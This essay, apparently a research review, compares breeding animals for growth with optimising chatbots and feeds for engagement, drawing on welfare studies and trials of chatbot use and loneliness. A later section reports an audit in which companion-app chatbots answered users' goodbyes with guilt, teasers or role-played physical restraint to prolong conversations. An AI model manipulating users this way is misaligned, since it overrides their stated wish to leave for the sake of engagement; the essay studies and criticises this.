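A toy model shows how this could reverse the old inference. Suppose an animal has R units of resources and puts a share *s* of them into growth. Growth is then sR, which leaves (1 − s)R for bone, immune defence and whatever else keeps the animal well. In an ordinary herd, *s* is about one half for every animal, while R ranges from 60 for a sick animal to 100 for a healthy one. Growth and the remainder therefore rise together from 30 to 50, so growth is a perfect guide to health.

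Breeders then raise *s* to 0.8. A healthy animal now grows at 80 and has 20 left over, less than the sickest animal in the original herd had. Anyone who extended the old straight line would have predicted 80 left over.

This is extremal Goodhart. In each generation the breeder can only pick parents from existing animals, but after fifty years of selection the flock consists of birds unlike any the original farmers had seen. The model is a simplification, because animals bred for growth also eat more, so R is not fixed. Still, the review cites a meta-analysis in which selecting poultry for faster growth had a large negative effect on immune function.

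### Three generations of broiler on the same feed

Early poultry geneticists had limited statistical tools, so they concentrated on traits that were worth money, easy to measure and highly heritable, such as body weight. The University of Alberta keeps two older strains of meat chicken. One has not been selected for growth since 1957, the other since 1978. For 56 days, researchers there raised 180 chicks of each strain alongside 180 of a commercial strain from 2005, in similar pens and on the same modern feed.

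At their fastest, the 1957 birds gained 23 grams a day, the 1978 birds 44 and the 2005 birds 104. From the age of four weeks, the 1957 birds weighed about a fifth as much as the 2005 birds. Over the first 42 days, the three strains used 2.9, 1.9 and 1.7 kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gained, though the 1957 figure is inflated because those birds wasted feed.

All the birds had the same housing and feed, so the difference in growth comes from breeding. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* cites an earlier comparison with a similar result, in which a 2001 strain reached 1.8 kilograms in 32 days and a 1957 strain took more than 100 days.

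The Alberta experiment measured growth and meat, so it provides little evidence about the birds' welfare. For instance, the researchers judged by eye from photographs that the 2005 birds stood with their legs further apart. Better evidence on welfare comes from commercial flocks.

### Poor walking in commercial flocks

In *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles, Kestin and colleagues surveyed 176 flocks belonging to five companies that together produced more than half of the UK's chicken. Trained vets visited each flock about three days before slaughter and watched at least 250 birds walk, or about 51,000 across all flocks. They gave each bird a gait score from 0 (completely normal) to 5 (unable to stand).

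The birds were 40 days old on average, and 27.6% of them scored 3 or worse. Only 2.2% walked normally, and 3.3% could hardly walk. Research with painkillers suggests that birds with a score of 3 can be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites studies in which lame birds chose feed that contained a painkiller, and others in which lame birds walked better after being given one. Knowles and colleagues regard their figures as conservative, partly because they cover only companies that volunteered. Farm workers had also already culled some of the lamest birds.

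The birds in these flocks were growing by about 100 grams a day, which under the old inference meant they were doing very well, but more than a quarter of them had trouble walking.

Breeding is not necessarily the only cause. Knowles and colleagues recorded about 150 facts on each flock and estimated how each one related to the average gait score when the others stayed constant. The table scales some of their estimates to changes a farmer might plausibly make. A minus sign means better walking.

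| Difference between flocks | Change in average gait score |
|---|---|
| Ten days older at assessment | +0.48 |
| Four more hours of darkness a day | −0.32 |
| All birds of breed A instead of breed B | −0.24 |
| Dusty or broken feed pellets instead of intact ones | −0.15 |
| Ten more kilograms of bird per square metre | +0.13 |

The breed estimate compares two modern commercial breeds, so it doesn't measure what fifty years of selection did to both. The husbandry estimates aren't fully separate from growth. Birds eat less in the dark, and probably also when the pellets are broken, so Knowles and colleagues think darkness and broken pellets help mainly by slowing growth. Housing can also harm legs more directly. *Animal Welfare and Food Safety Aspects of Confining Broiler Chickens to Cages* cites a 1980 study that found curled toes in 20 to 60% of caged broilers, against 12 to 13% of those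 in floor pens.

A better way to isolate the effect of breeding is to raise fast- and slower-growing strains under the same conditions. *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics* compared strains raised this way just before the birds reached 2.3 kilograms. The slower-growing birds walked better and had fewer sores on their feet and hocks. They also had less leg angulation, but more abnormalities in the growth plates of their bones.

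A Danish study, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, found no significant difference in leg disorders between production types. It examined birds that had died or that farmers had put down, so it provides little evidence about how the survivors walked, but it is a reason to doubt that faster growth always comes with bad legs.

Lameness also varied widely between the companies in the British survey. At one, 8.5% of birds scored 3 or worse on the first visit, compared with 23 to 30% at the other four. Breeding for growth seems to have made the birds much easier to harm, but how many become lame still depends on the farm.

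### Milk yield and the cow's energy

Dairy cows have changed in a similar way. *The Impacts of Climate Change Mitigation Strategies on Animal Welfare* reports that the average American cow produced 2,074 kilograms of milk in 1944 and 9,193 in 2007. Much of the increase came from genetics, but cows' diets also changed, and national averages cannot separate the two effects the way the Alberta experiment did for chickens.

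*Research in Reproduction* explains that a very high milk yield leaves a cow using more energy than she takes in when an embryo should implant, and that about 60% of pregnancy attempts fail for one reason or another. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) points out that past breeding goals centred on growth and neglected fertility, health and welfare. Farmers now cull cows early because of infertility, lameness, diseased claws and mastitis (an infection of the udder).

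Infertility is weak evidence of poor welfare, because a cow that fails to conceive isn't necessarily suffering. Lameness and mastitis are much better evidence because both are painful. But infertility does show that a high yield no longer implies that a cow's body has resources to spare, and the old inference from high yield to good welfare depended on that.

### Selecting a product by how much people use it

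Suppose a company shows two versions of its chatbot to two random groups of users, keeps the version that people use more, and repeats the test every few weeks. The company is then selecting for engagement. It chooses this trait for the same reason broiler breeders choose growth, which is that the records already exist. It can also defend the choice with the same kind of inference, that people wouldn't keep coming back to something that did them no good.

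Within an ordinary range, use of a chatbot is often a sign that it helps. People drop products that don't help them, and even a chatbot used purely for company can do some good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal did and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

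Chatbots have changed over successive generations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulating emotion or signalling personal interest in the user. Another AI model graded the replies from 1 to 10, and the average score rose by almost a point a year. Because this is a trend and not an experiment like Alberta's, it doesn't show whether developers selected for warmth or for something else that also increased warmth.

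The user's day corresponds to the animal's limited resources, because an hour with a chatbot is an hour not spent with friends or asleep. If differences in use mostly reflect how helpful people find the product, more use will go with more benefit. But if the product gets better at taking hours from the rest of people's lives, more use could go with less benefit, as in the toy model. Researchers can therefore check whether chatbot use displaces human company and whether heavy use does more harm than moderate use.

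### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks. Each group combined one way of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one kind of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

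In the revised version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions made a significant difference to these outcomes. An earlier summary from MIT Media Lab had described differences between the conditions, including more loneliness but less dependence among people assigned to personal conversations. In every condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it.

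The researchers let participants decide how much to use the chatbot instead of randomizing it, so heavy use may not cause loneliness the way fast growth causes lameness in broilers. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both. MIT Media Lab says the design cannot establish causation for factors such as how long people used the chatbot. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether chatbot use in general was good or bad for people.

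### Better tests of which way the effect runs

One approach is to follow people long enough to see whether chatbot use or loneliness changes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. Increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, the significant result was the reverse, and people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls both directions plausible and describes loneliness leading to chatbot use as the intuitive one. Neither direction is well established, though, if the result depends on the questionnaire.

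*Living with AI Companions* has a similar limit. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used companions more at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, which is consistent with companion use displacing that time. But the study measured later use, time with people and later well-being in the second survey, so it cannot establish which came first.

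In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, assigned at random. The participants had all been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

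Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, without working fewer hours. Some of them said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group. Their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly at either point.

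This is much better evidence than a correlation with use that people chose for themselves, but participants knew whether they were abstaining, and they reported their own loneliness. The people who remained in each group may also not be comparable, because about 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results.

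Taken at face value, the experiment supports displacement but not an extremal reversal. If heavy use caused the harm, heavy users should have gained the most from stopping, but the effect did not vary with how much time people said they spent on AI each day. It was larger for people with older accounts. However, the study could easily have missed a reversal, because it excluded people who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day and anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week. The second group probably includes the people most attached to AI. A survey of lameness would similarly miss the worst cases if it counted only birds that could walk to the surveyor.

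Kirk and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of the amount of use. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people from the same pool talk to one once. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. These were separate trials, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to daily or single use, and ten minutes a day is not heavy use.

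Whether a chatbot leaves someone worse off also depends on what it replaces. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports on an experiment in which a human peer relieved first-year students' loneliness more than a chatbot did. The researchers caution that this does not show chatbots make people lonelier, and the chatbot did seem to ease bad moods. For a student who would otherwise have texted nobody, the chatbot may have been an improvement.

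There is now fairly good evidence that AI use displaces some human contact, but poor evidence that its effect turns harmful only at high levels of use. Finding such a turning point would require randomly assigning people to several levels of use, including high ones, and no study discussed here did that.

### Balancing the goal or stopping early

Animal breeders have tried two repairs: selecting for other traits alongside yield, and stopping short of the fastest growth.

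A *selection index* scores each possible parent on a weighted sum of traits, such as

I = w₁ × milk + w₂ × fertility.

In an invented example, breeders know each animal's genetic value for milk yield and fertility exactly, measure both traits in standard deviations, and the genetic correlation between them is −0.4. If they select on milk alone, hard enough to raise it by 1, fertility falls by 0.4. If they give fertility 0.4 times the weight of milk and select equally hard, fertility stays constant and milk still rises by √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92. With equal weights, both traits rise by about 0.55. Halting the decline in fertility therefore reduces the gain in milk by only 8%, while raising both traits equally reduces it by 45%.

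Real breeders know an animal's fertility less precisely than its yield, so the real loss is larger. *Research in Reproduction* recommends that dairy breeders move towards weighting several traits, but also calls for better ways to detect when cows are fertile and to understand early pregnancy loss. An index also protects only the traits it includes. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* warns that the traits most at risk are those that breeders leave out of their goal because nobody has recognized their importance.

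Slower-growing broilers are the clearest case of stopping early. In the comparison at 2.3 kilograms, they walked better and had fewer sores. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that one such strain would take 56 days to reach 2.2 kilograms, compared with 34 or 35 days for current fast-growing birds. It would also need 27% more feed energy, which raises the price of chicken and probably its environmental impact. Because the slower bird would live about three weeks longer, the change is only good for it if those weeks are worth living.

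The same calculation suggests that pushing further would gain little. Breeding broilers to their apparent biological limit would bring slaughter forward by just 1.2 days and save 8% of the feed energy. When the last stretch of optimization adds so little and carries the highest risk to the goal, it makes sense to skip it, even without knowing exactly where the harm begins.

For an AI product, the crudest equivalent of a slower-growing strain of chicken is a time limit. Current evidence doesn't support any particular limit, and a cap would restrict someone who spends three hours on a tax return as much as someone who has stopped seeing friends. A company could instead stop rewarding extra use. When testing a new version, it would give credit for doing what people came for, but none for keeping them longer after that. The company would lose some revenue and, like a farmer who switches to slower-growing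 birds when others don't, might lose customers to competitors.

With an index, the company would choose between versions based on both use and outcomes such as loneliness or time spent with other people, giving the outcomes enough weight that they don't get worse. It would have to measure these outcomes in randomized groups, because a simple correlation would mix up the product's effects on people with differences in who chooses to use it. Detecting an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found would take at least hundreds of participants, and far more to compare two similar versions, but a large company has enough users.

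It would also help to wait a few weeks before comparing users' ratings. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, people at first rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than models that avoided relationships. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, and people never rated the relationship-seeking models significantly more helpful overall. A developer would therefore have much less reason to prefer those models after a month than after the first conversation.

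## What animals work for, what people click on, and whether it does them good

A chicken's weight doesn't show what the chicken wants, so welfare scientists also let animals choose between options and record what they pick. They reason that animals should tend to choose what is good for them, because ancestors that preferred harmful things left fewer descendants. Companies that run feeds and chatbots similarly infer what people want from what they click on and how long they stay. Economists call the assumption that people's choices show what they want *revealed preference*.

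Two steps in this reasoning can fail. An animal or a person may choose something without really wanting it, and may want something that does them no good.

### Preference tests

In the simplest preference test, researchers give an animal two options and record which one it approaches first, uses for longer or consumes more of. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, tested six macaques this way with five liquids, including banana juice, salt water and bitter quinine. Each session offered two bottles for 15 minutes. The researchers tested all ten possible pairs, then repeated them with the bottles swapped in case a monkey favoured one side.

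The biologist Marian Dawkins used choice tests to study battery cages, the small wire cages in which many egg producers kept hens. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), she gave hens continuous access to both a battery cage and a larger indoor pen with wood shavings on the floor. To her surprise, they showed no preference. They clearly preferred an outdoor run to a battery cage, but hens from battery cages did so only after they had got used to the run.

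If Dawkins had stopped after the first experiment, a cage manufacturer could have claimed that hens don't mind cages. She suggested that the hens may not have seen the pen as different enough from the cage. Pfefferle and colleagues point out that an animal may show no preference because it values both options equally or because the test failed to measure its preference. They cite mice that strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In a T-shaped maze with one drink at the end of each arm, the same mice went to both arms equally often and hardly drank anything.

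A clear preference can mislead too, because the animal can only choose from what the experimenter offers. Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, found that hens chose a small cage with a grass floor over a larger one with a wire floor. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (Dawkins, 1981), hens even entered cages where they could hardly turn around if those cages had litter, the loose material that hens scratch in. This is good evidence that flooring matters a great deal to hens, but not that a tiny cage with litter is a decent place to live. The same hens preferred larger cages to smaller ones when only size differed.

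These tests also record what Dawkins calls the hens' immediate response to their surroundings. A hen picks the floor that suits her now. She can't know whether it will give her a foot infection in six months, so the test won't detect that risk.

### Making animals pay

A preference test shows which option an animal prefers, but not how strongly. A hen that picks litter over wire nine times out of ten may need litter badly or may just find it slightly nicer. To distinguish these cases, welfare scientists borrowed the idea of consumer demand from economics. According to *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, Dawkins introduced the idea to the field. The experimenter makes the animal work for access, for example by pecking a key or pushing a heavy door, and increases the work required step by step.

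*Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains how to read the results by plotting how much the animal consumes against the work required. If consumption hardly falls as the work increases, the good is a necessity, and if it falls steeply, the good is a luxury. Suppose a hen first has to peck once for each visit to a feeder and later four times. If she cuts her visits from 20 a day to 18, she makes 72 pecks a day instead of 20, so food is a necessity. If the same increase makes her cut her visits to a shiny toy from 20 a day to 5, she makes 20 pecks a day, as before, so the toy is a luxury.

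How hard an animal works to reach something means little without a comparison. In *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?*, turkeys pushed weighted doors to reach different kinds of flooring, and the researchers compared the heaviest door they would push with how hard they worked for feed. Leaving didn't take this effort, so a turkey facing a heavy door could visit less often and stay longer. The researchers therefore recorded both how often the birds visited and how long they stayed, since fewer visits alone might have looked like weaker demand.

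Demand tests have problems too. An animal with nothing to do in its cage may find pressing a lever rewarding in itself, which makes the good behind the lever look more valuable than it is. Results also depend on the method. Dawkins's hens put flooring ahead of space, but in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* (Lagadic and Faure, 1987), hens that had to perform a trained action for what they wanted gave litter a low priority compared with a bigger cage.

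The tests are still useful, although a demand test measures only how hard an animal will work for something. Before choice tests, people argued about cages largely by imagining themselves as hens. The tests at least let people check those guesses against how hens behave.

### The rat and the electrode

In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds placed a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open field and gave it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received one (National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, 1999). Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves, and published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954). Rats pressed a lever repeatedly for the stimulation, in some later experiments at the expense of food.

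A demand test would class this current as a necessity, because a rat that will do almost any amount of work for it has the same demand curve as one that will do so for food. The test misses that the rat needs food to survive and doesn't need the current.

This is extremal Goodhart. Among the things rats evolved with, such as grain, water, nests and mates, the ones they work hardest for are mostly things they need. Rats did not evolve with electrodes, but they can work harder for the current than for any of those things. The case also has a causal side, because the current acts on the brain somewhere between the benefit and the effort, much as the vet's painkiller on the dairy farm acted between the diseased foot and the limp. But the experimenter's mistake would be to apply a rule learned from ordinary goods to a very unusual one.

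### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge developed a theory that distinguishes "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the pull towards it. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that "wanting" in this sense need not be conscious, aim at any goal or feel pleasant. The lever pressing could therefore reflect "wanting", although the obvious explanation is that the current feels wonderful.

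*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes how Robinson and Berridge came to this view. In the 1980s, most researchers thought dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, and at first both agreed. But repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more reactive. If dopamine produced pleasure, people with addictions should enjoy their drug more over time and need less of it, and nobody thought this described addiction.

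The main evidence comes from measuring pleasure without relying on choice. An experimenter puts a taste directly into an animal's mouth and records its facial reactions, so the animal doesn't have to approach, choose or even swallow the food. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that when researchers damage the dopamine system or block its receptors, animals change how much they voluntarily eat, but their facial reactions to tastes may stay the same. A change in either motivation or pleasure can alter what an animal eats or chooses.

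"Wanting" also seems to be sturdier than "liking". According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, small, easily disrupted patches of brain tissue generate "liking", while "wanting" relies on a large and robust dopamine system. That may be one reason intense desires are more common than intense pleasures.

A sceptic can object that a facial reaction is another proxy. A rat's face might respond to sugar by reflex while the rat feels nothing, or keep responding after the feeling has faded, which is the problem of other minds again. The sceptic could also object that experiments on dopamine and tastes in animals are very different from a person scrolling through videos. Both objections are reasonable, and the second is a good reason not to claim on this evidence that an app "hijacks dopamine". But the case against inferring benefit from effort requires only that wanting and liking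 *can* diverge, and the results on eating and facial reactions make that likely. The electrode results add a separate concern, since even intense pleasure might lead an animal to go without food.

### A model of users who cannot stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies a similar idea to online platforms. Its example is a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

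Their model gives each user two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. *System 2* thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. A session then has two phases:

- At first, system 2 still benefits. After each item it wants to continue with probability *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item is worth *v* on average but takes time worth *W*, so the net benefit is v − W per item.
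- Eventually system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to catch system 1. Each item catches it with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*. The user therefore consumes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one wastes time worth W.

The expected length of a session, T, and its expected benefit to the user, S, are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

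S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Moreishness increases the length of a session (T) and reduces its benefit to the user (S). If S would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, so T and S are both zero. The platform can observe T but not S.

The table works this out for an invented platform with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
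| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third rows look identical in the platform's logs, but one change helped the user and the other took away most of the benefit. In the last row, the platform has maximized engagement by making content more moreish, and its users gain nothing. If it makes the content any more moreish, they quit abruptly, just after their longest sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey".

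Moreish content may also be better, since a gripping video is often a good one. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of 6, when sessions are 11 items long, but falls to zero as sessions keep lengthening to about 18.6 items. Growth in broilers follows the same extremal pattern.

The platform in this model aims only to make users happy, but it fails because it assumes that users' behaviour shows what they prefer. The model is optimistic in one respect. It assumes that System 2 correctly predicts how a session will go before the user opens the app, so users never do worse on average than if they had stayed away. People who expect to watch for five minutes and regularly watch for fifty could do worse than if they had stayed away.

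### What Twitter users said they wanted

The model shows only that engagement and benefit could diverge. To find out whether they do, researchers need to compare engagement with another measure, and the most convenient one is what people say they want.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and reported how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

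Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side. They also made readers feel a little happier. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

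Overall, the ranking did about as well as showing the newest tweets first, though it did worse on politics, so it would be wrong to say that it gave people what they didn't want. Still, that result is unimpressive for a system that predicts ten kinds of engagement. Dawkins's first experiment also suggests that hens that see little difference between a battery cage and an indoor pen may still greatly prefer to be outside. Similarly, people who rate two versions of Twitter about equally may be better off with neither.

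A later audit suggests that the *kind* of engagement matters. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with each user's stated values. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the algorithm promoted values that correlated negatively with users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, who showed a very slight match in a replication.

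People's likes and reposts correlated fairly well with their values (0.22 to 0.41). Their replies hardly did (0.06 for Republicans, −0.07 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues found that replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, but they report that X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If so, an algorithm could learn to show people what annoys them. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test of this explanation, and their data on individual engagement are sparse (961 events from 149 people).

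### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Saying goodbye is about as clear a statement of preference as a chatbot user can make. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond to it. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

The researchers then tested six popular apps, running 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a scripted goodbye and recorded the reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or role-playing a physical attempt to stop them leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product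 called Flourish, never used these tactics.

The audit shows how these apps behave, but not why. A company might have written such replies deliberately, or it might have trained its model to increase engagement and got them as a result. A chatbot playing a jealous lover might also produce them because jealous lovers in fiction talk that way.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, then choose a goodbye message and send it. The companion gave a randomly chosen reply, either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. After the neutral goodbye, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. All five manipulative replies kept them longer. The most effective was the one in which the companion said it wanted to tell them one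 more thing before they went, after which they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

Expected enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a second experiment with 1,160 participants, the teaser made people more curious (about 68 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 to 52 after a neutral goodbye), but their expected enjoyment of continuing was between 56 and 58 in every group. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations from the first experiment that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite, and some told the companion to take care of itself.

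These results loosely resemble wanting without liking. But curiosity is an ordinary conscious motive, and nobody measured how much people enjoyed the extra conversation. Asking "what is it?" is also a sensible reply to someone who says they have one more thing to tell you, while a neutral goodbye leaves nothing to reply to. The extra time was less than a minute and a half. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of harm, but much better evidence that a company can raise engagement without offering people anything they expect to enjoy more.

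The failure here is more causal than extremal. A long conversation suggests a good one partly because people leave when they have had enough. A reply that delays their leaving makes the conversation longer but no better, so length becomes a less reliable sign of quality.

Complaints would not reliably expose the problem either. In a further study, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The rating was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after the teaser, although people considered the teaser more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. A company that tested replies for both engagement and users' intention to quit would drop the arm-grabbing and keep the teaser.

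### In defence of engagement

Engagement often tracks value, and the participants in Milli and colleagues' audit rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall. Engagement data are also plentiful, while few people answer surveys, so a platform that ignored engagement would know very little about most of its users.

Economists have long distrusted stated preferences because people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear, and their answers may not predict what they do. Milli and colleagues tested ranking by stated preference. They re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets according to that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving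 people the tweets they said they wanted may therefore have reinforced what they already believed. With only about twenty tweets per person, the researchers could not tell whether readers would have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents.

So neither measure establishes what benefits people, and a disagreement between them doesn't show which is wrong. Someone who says they want documentaries but watches comedies may be giving in to impulse, or may have set too high a standard for how to spend an evening. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that system 2's preferences are the right ones.

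Combining the two seems better than choosing between them. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention, so it may cost companies less than they fear.

### Which checks carry over

Dawkins's outdoor run shows why a preference test should include an alternative that might be much better. A company that compares only versions of its own feed is like an experimenter who offers animals only a choice of cages. It could also pay some users to stay off the feed for a while and compare them with the rest, as Zhao and colleagues did with AI assistants.

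Preference tests also need to account for familiarity. Battery hens needed time to get used to the run, and people who have used one kind of content feed for years may need time with another before their opinion of it is informative. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (Hildebrandt, 2022) argues that recommender systems help produce the preferences they measure, so people's existing tastes are also a poor baseline.

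Pfefferle and colleagues offer two checks for combining many paired choices into one ranking. One counts circular results, in which a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The other measures how far individuals disagree with the group's ranking. A company could easily apply both to versions of a product. If the disagreement is large, the winning version may suit few actual users, which is a real danger if Democrats and Republicans respond to the same feed as differently as Epstein and colleagues found.

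Making users work for access transfers less well, but a company could learn something from where it adds a delay. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, while system 1 keeps the session going. A company could randomly give some users a short delay before the app opens and others a short pause between videos. If the opening delay hardly reduces visits but the pause makes sessions much shorter, many of those videos were probably moreish and not much wanted. The pause would annoy contented viewers too, so the company would need a benchmark, as feed was for the turkeys. It could perhaps use the effect of the same pause on messages from friends. This test would still miss the people most at risk, because somebody with a compulsion may put up with both delays, just as the rat keeps pressing.

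The taste test is the most useful model for them because it measures the reaction to a reward without requiring the animal to seek it. Milli and colleagues did something similar when they showed people tweets in random order and asked about every one, including those the person would have scrolled past. A companion app could test its goodbyes the same way. It would let a randomly chosen half of its users leave at once, show the others the teaser, and ask everyone the next day whether the conversation had ended too early, too late or at the right time.

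## Causal failure: removing the sign of distress instead of its cause

A companion app that delays people's goodbyes makes conversations longer without making them better. Farmers can likewise improve a welfare indicator without fixing the problem behind it. When pigs bite each other's tails, the wounds suggest something is wrong in the pen. The farmer can improve the pen, or cut off part of every pig's tail so that there is less to bite.

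A tail wound is both a harm in itself and a sign of another harm, so preventing the wound without addressing its cause is not obviously wrong. It spares the pig some pain, but whatever made its neighbour bite may still be there.

### Tail docking

Most conventional pig farms in the EU dock their pigs' tails, although EU law allows this only as an exception. *Provision of straw by a foraging tower* explains that before docking, a farm must have evidence of biting injuries and must have dealt with inadequate housing and management.

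*A High Enrichment Replenishment Rate Reduces Damaging Behaviors and Increases Growth Rate* describes tail biting as redirected foraging. Pigs are strongly inclined to root, sniff and chew, and in a bare pen there is little to chew except other pigs. *Use of organic material provided by an automatic enrichment device* names the lack of suitable material as one of the main causes, but also lists genetics, feed, disease, crowding and indoor climate. In its simplest form, the causal path is

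barren pen → frustrated foraging → biting → wounds.

Tail docking reduces biting among pigs without changing the pen they live in. Nobody fully understands why it works, but *The Relationship between Carcass Condemnations and Tail Lesion in Swine* suggests that a short tail without long hairs at the tip may be less attractive to bite.

Docking does reduce tail biting. *Save the pig tail* cites a survey of 27,870 pigs at six UK abattoirs, which found tail biting in 2.4% of docked pigs and 8.5% of undocked ones. Taken at face value, these figures mean that farmers dock about 16 pigs for each one they save from being bitten. But the pigs weren't assigned to docking at random, and farmers who leave tails on may also keep their pigs better. If so, docking prevents more biting than the comparison suggests.

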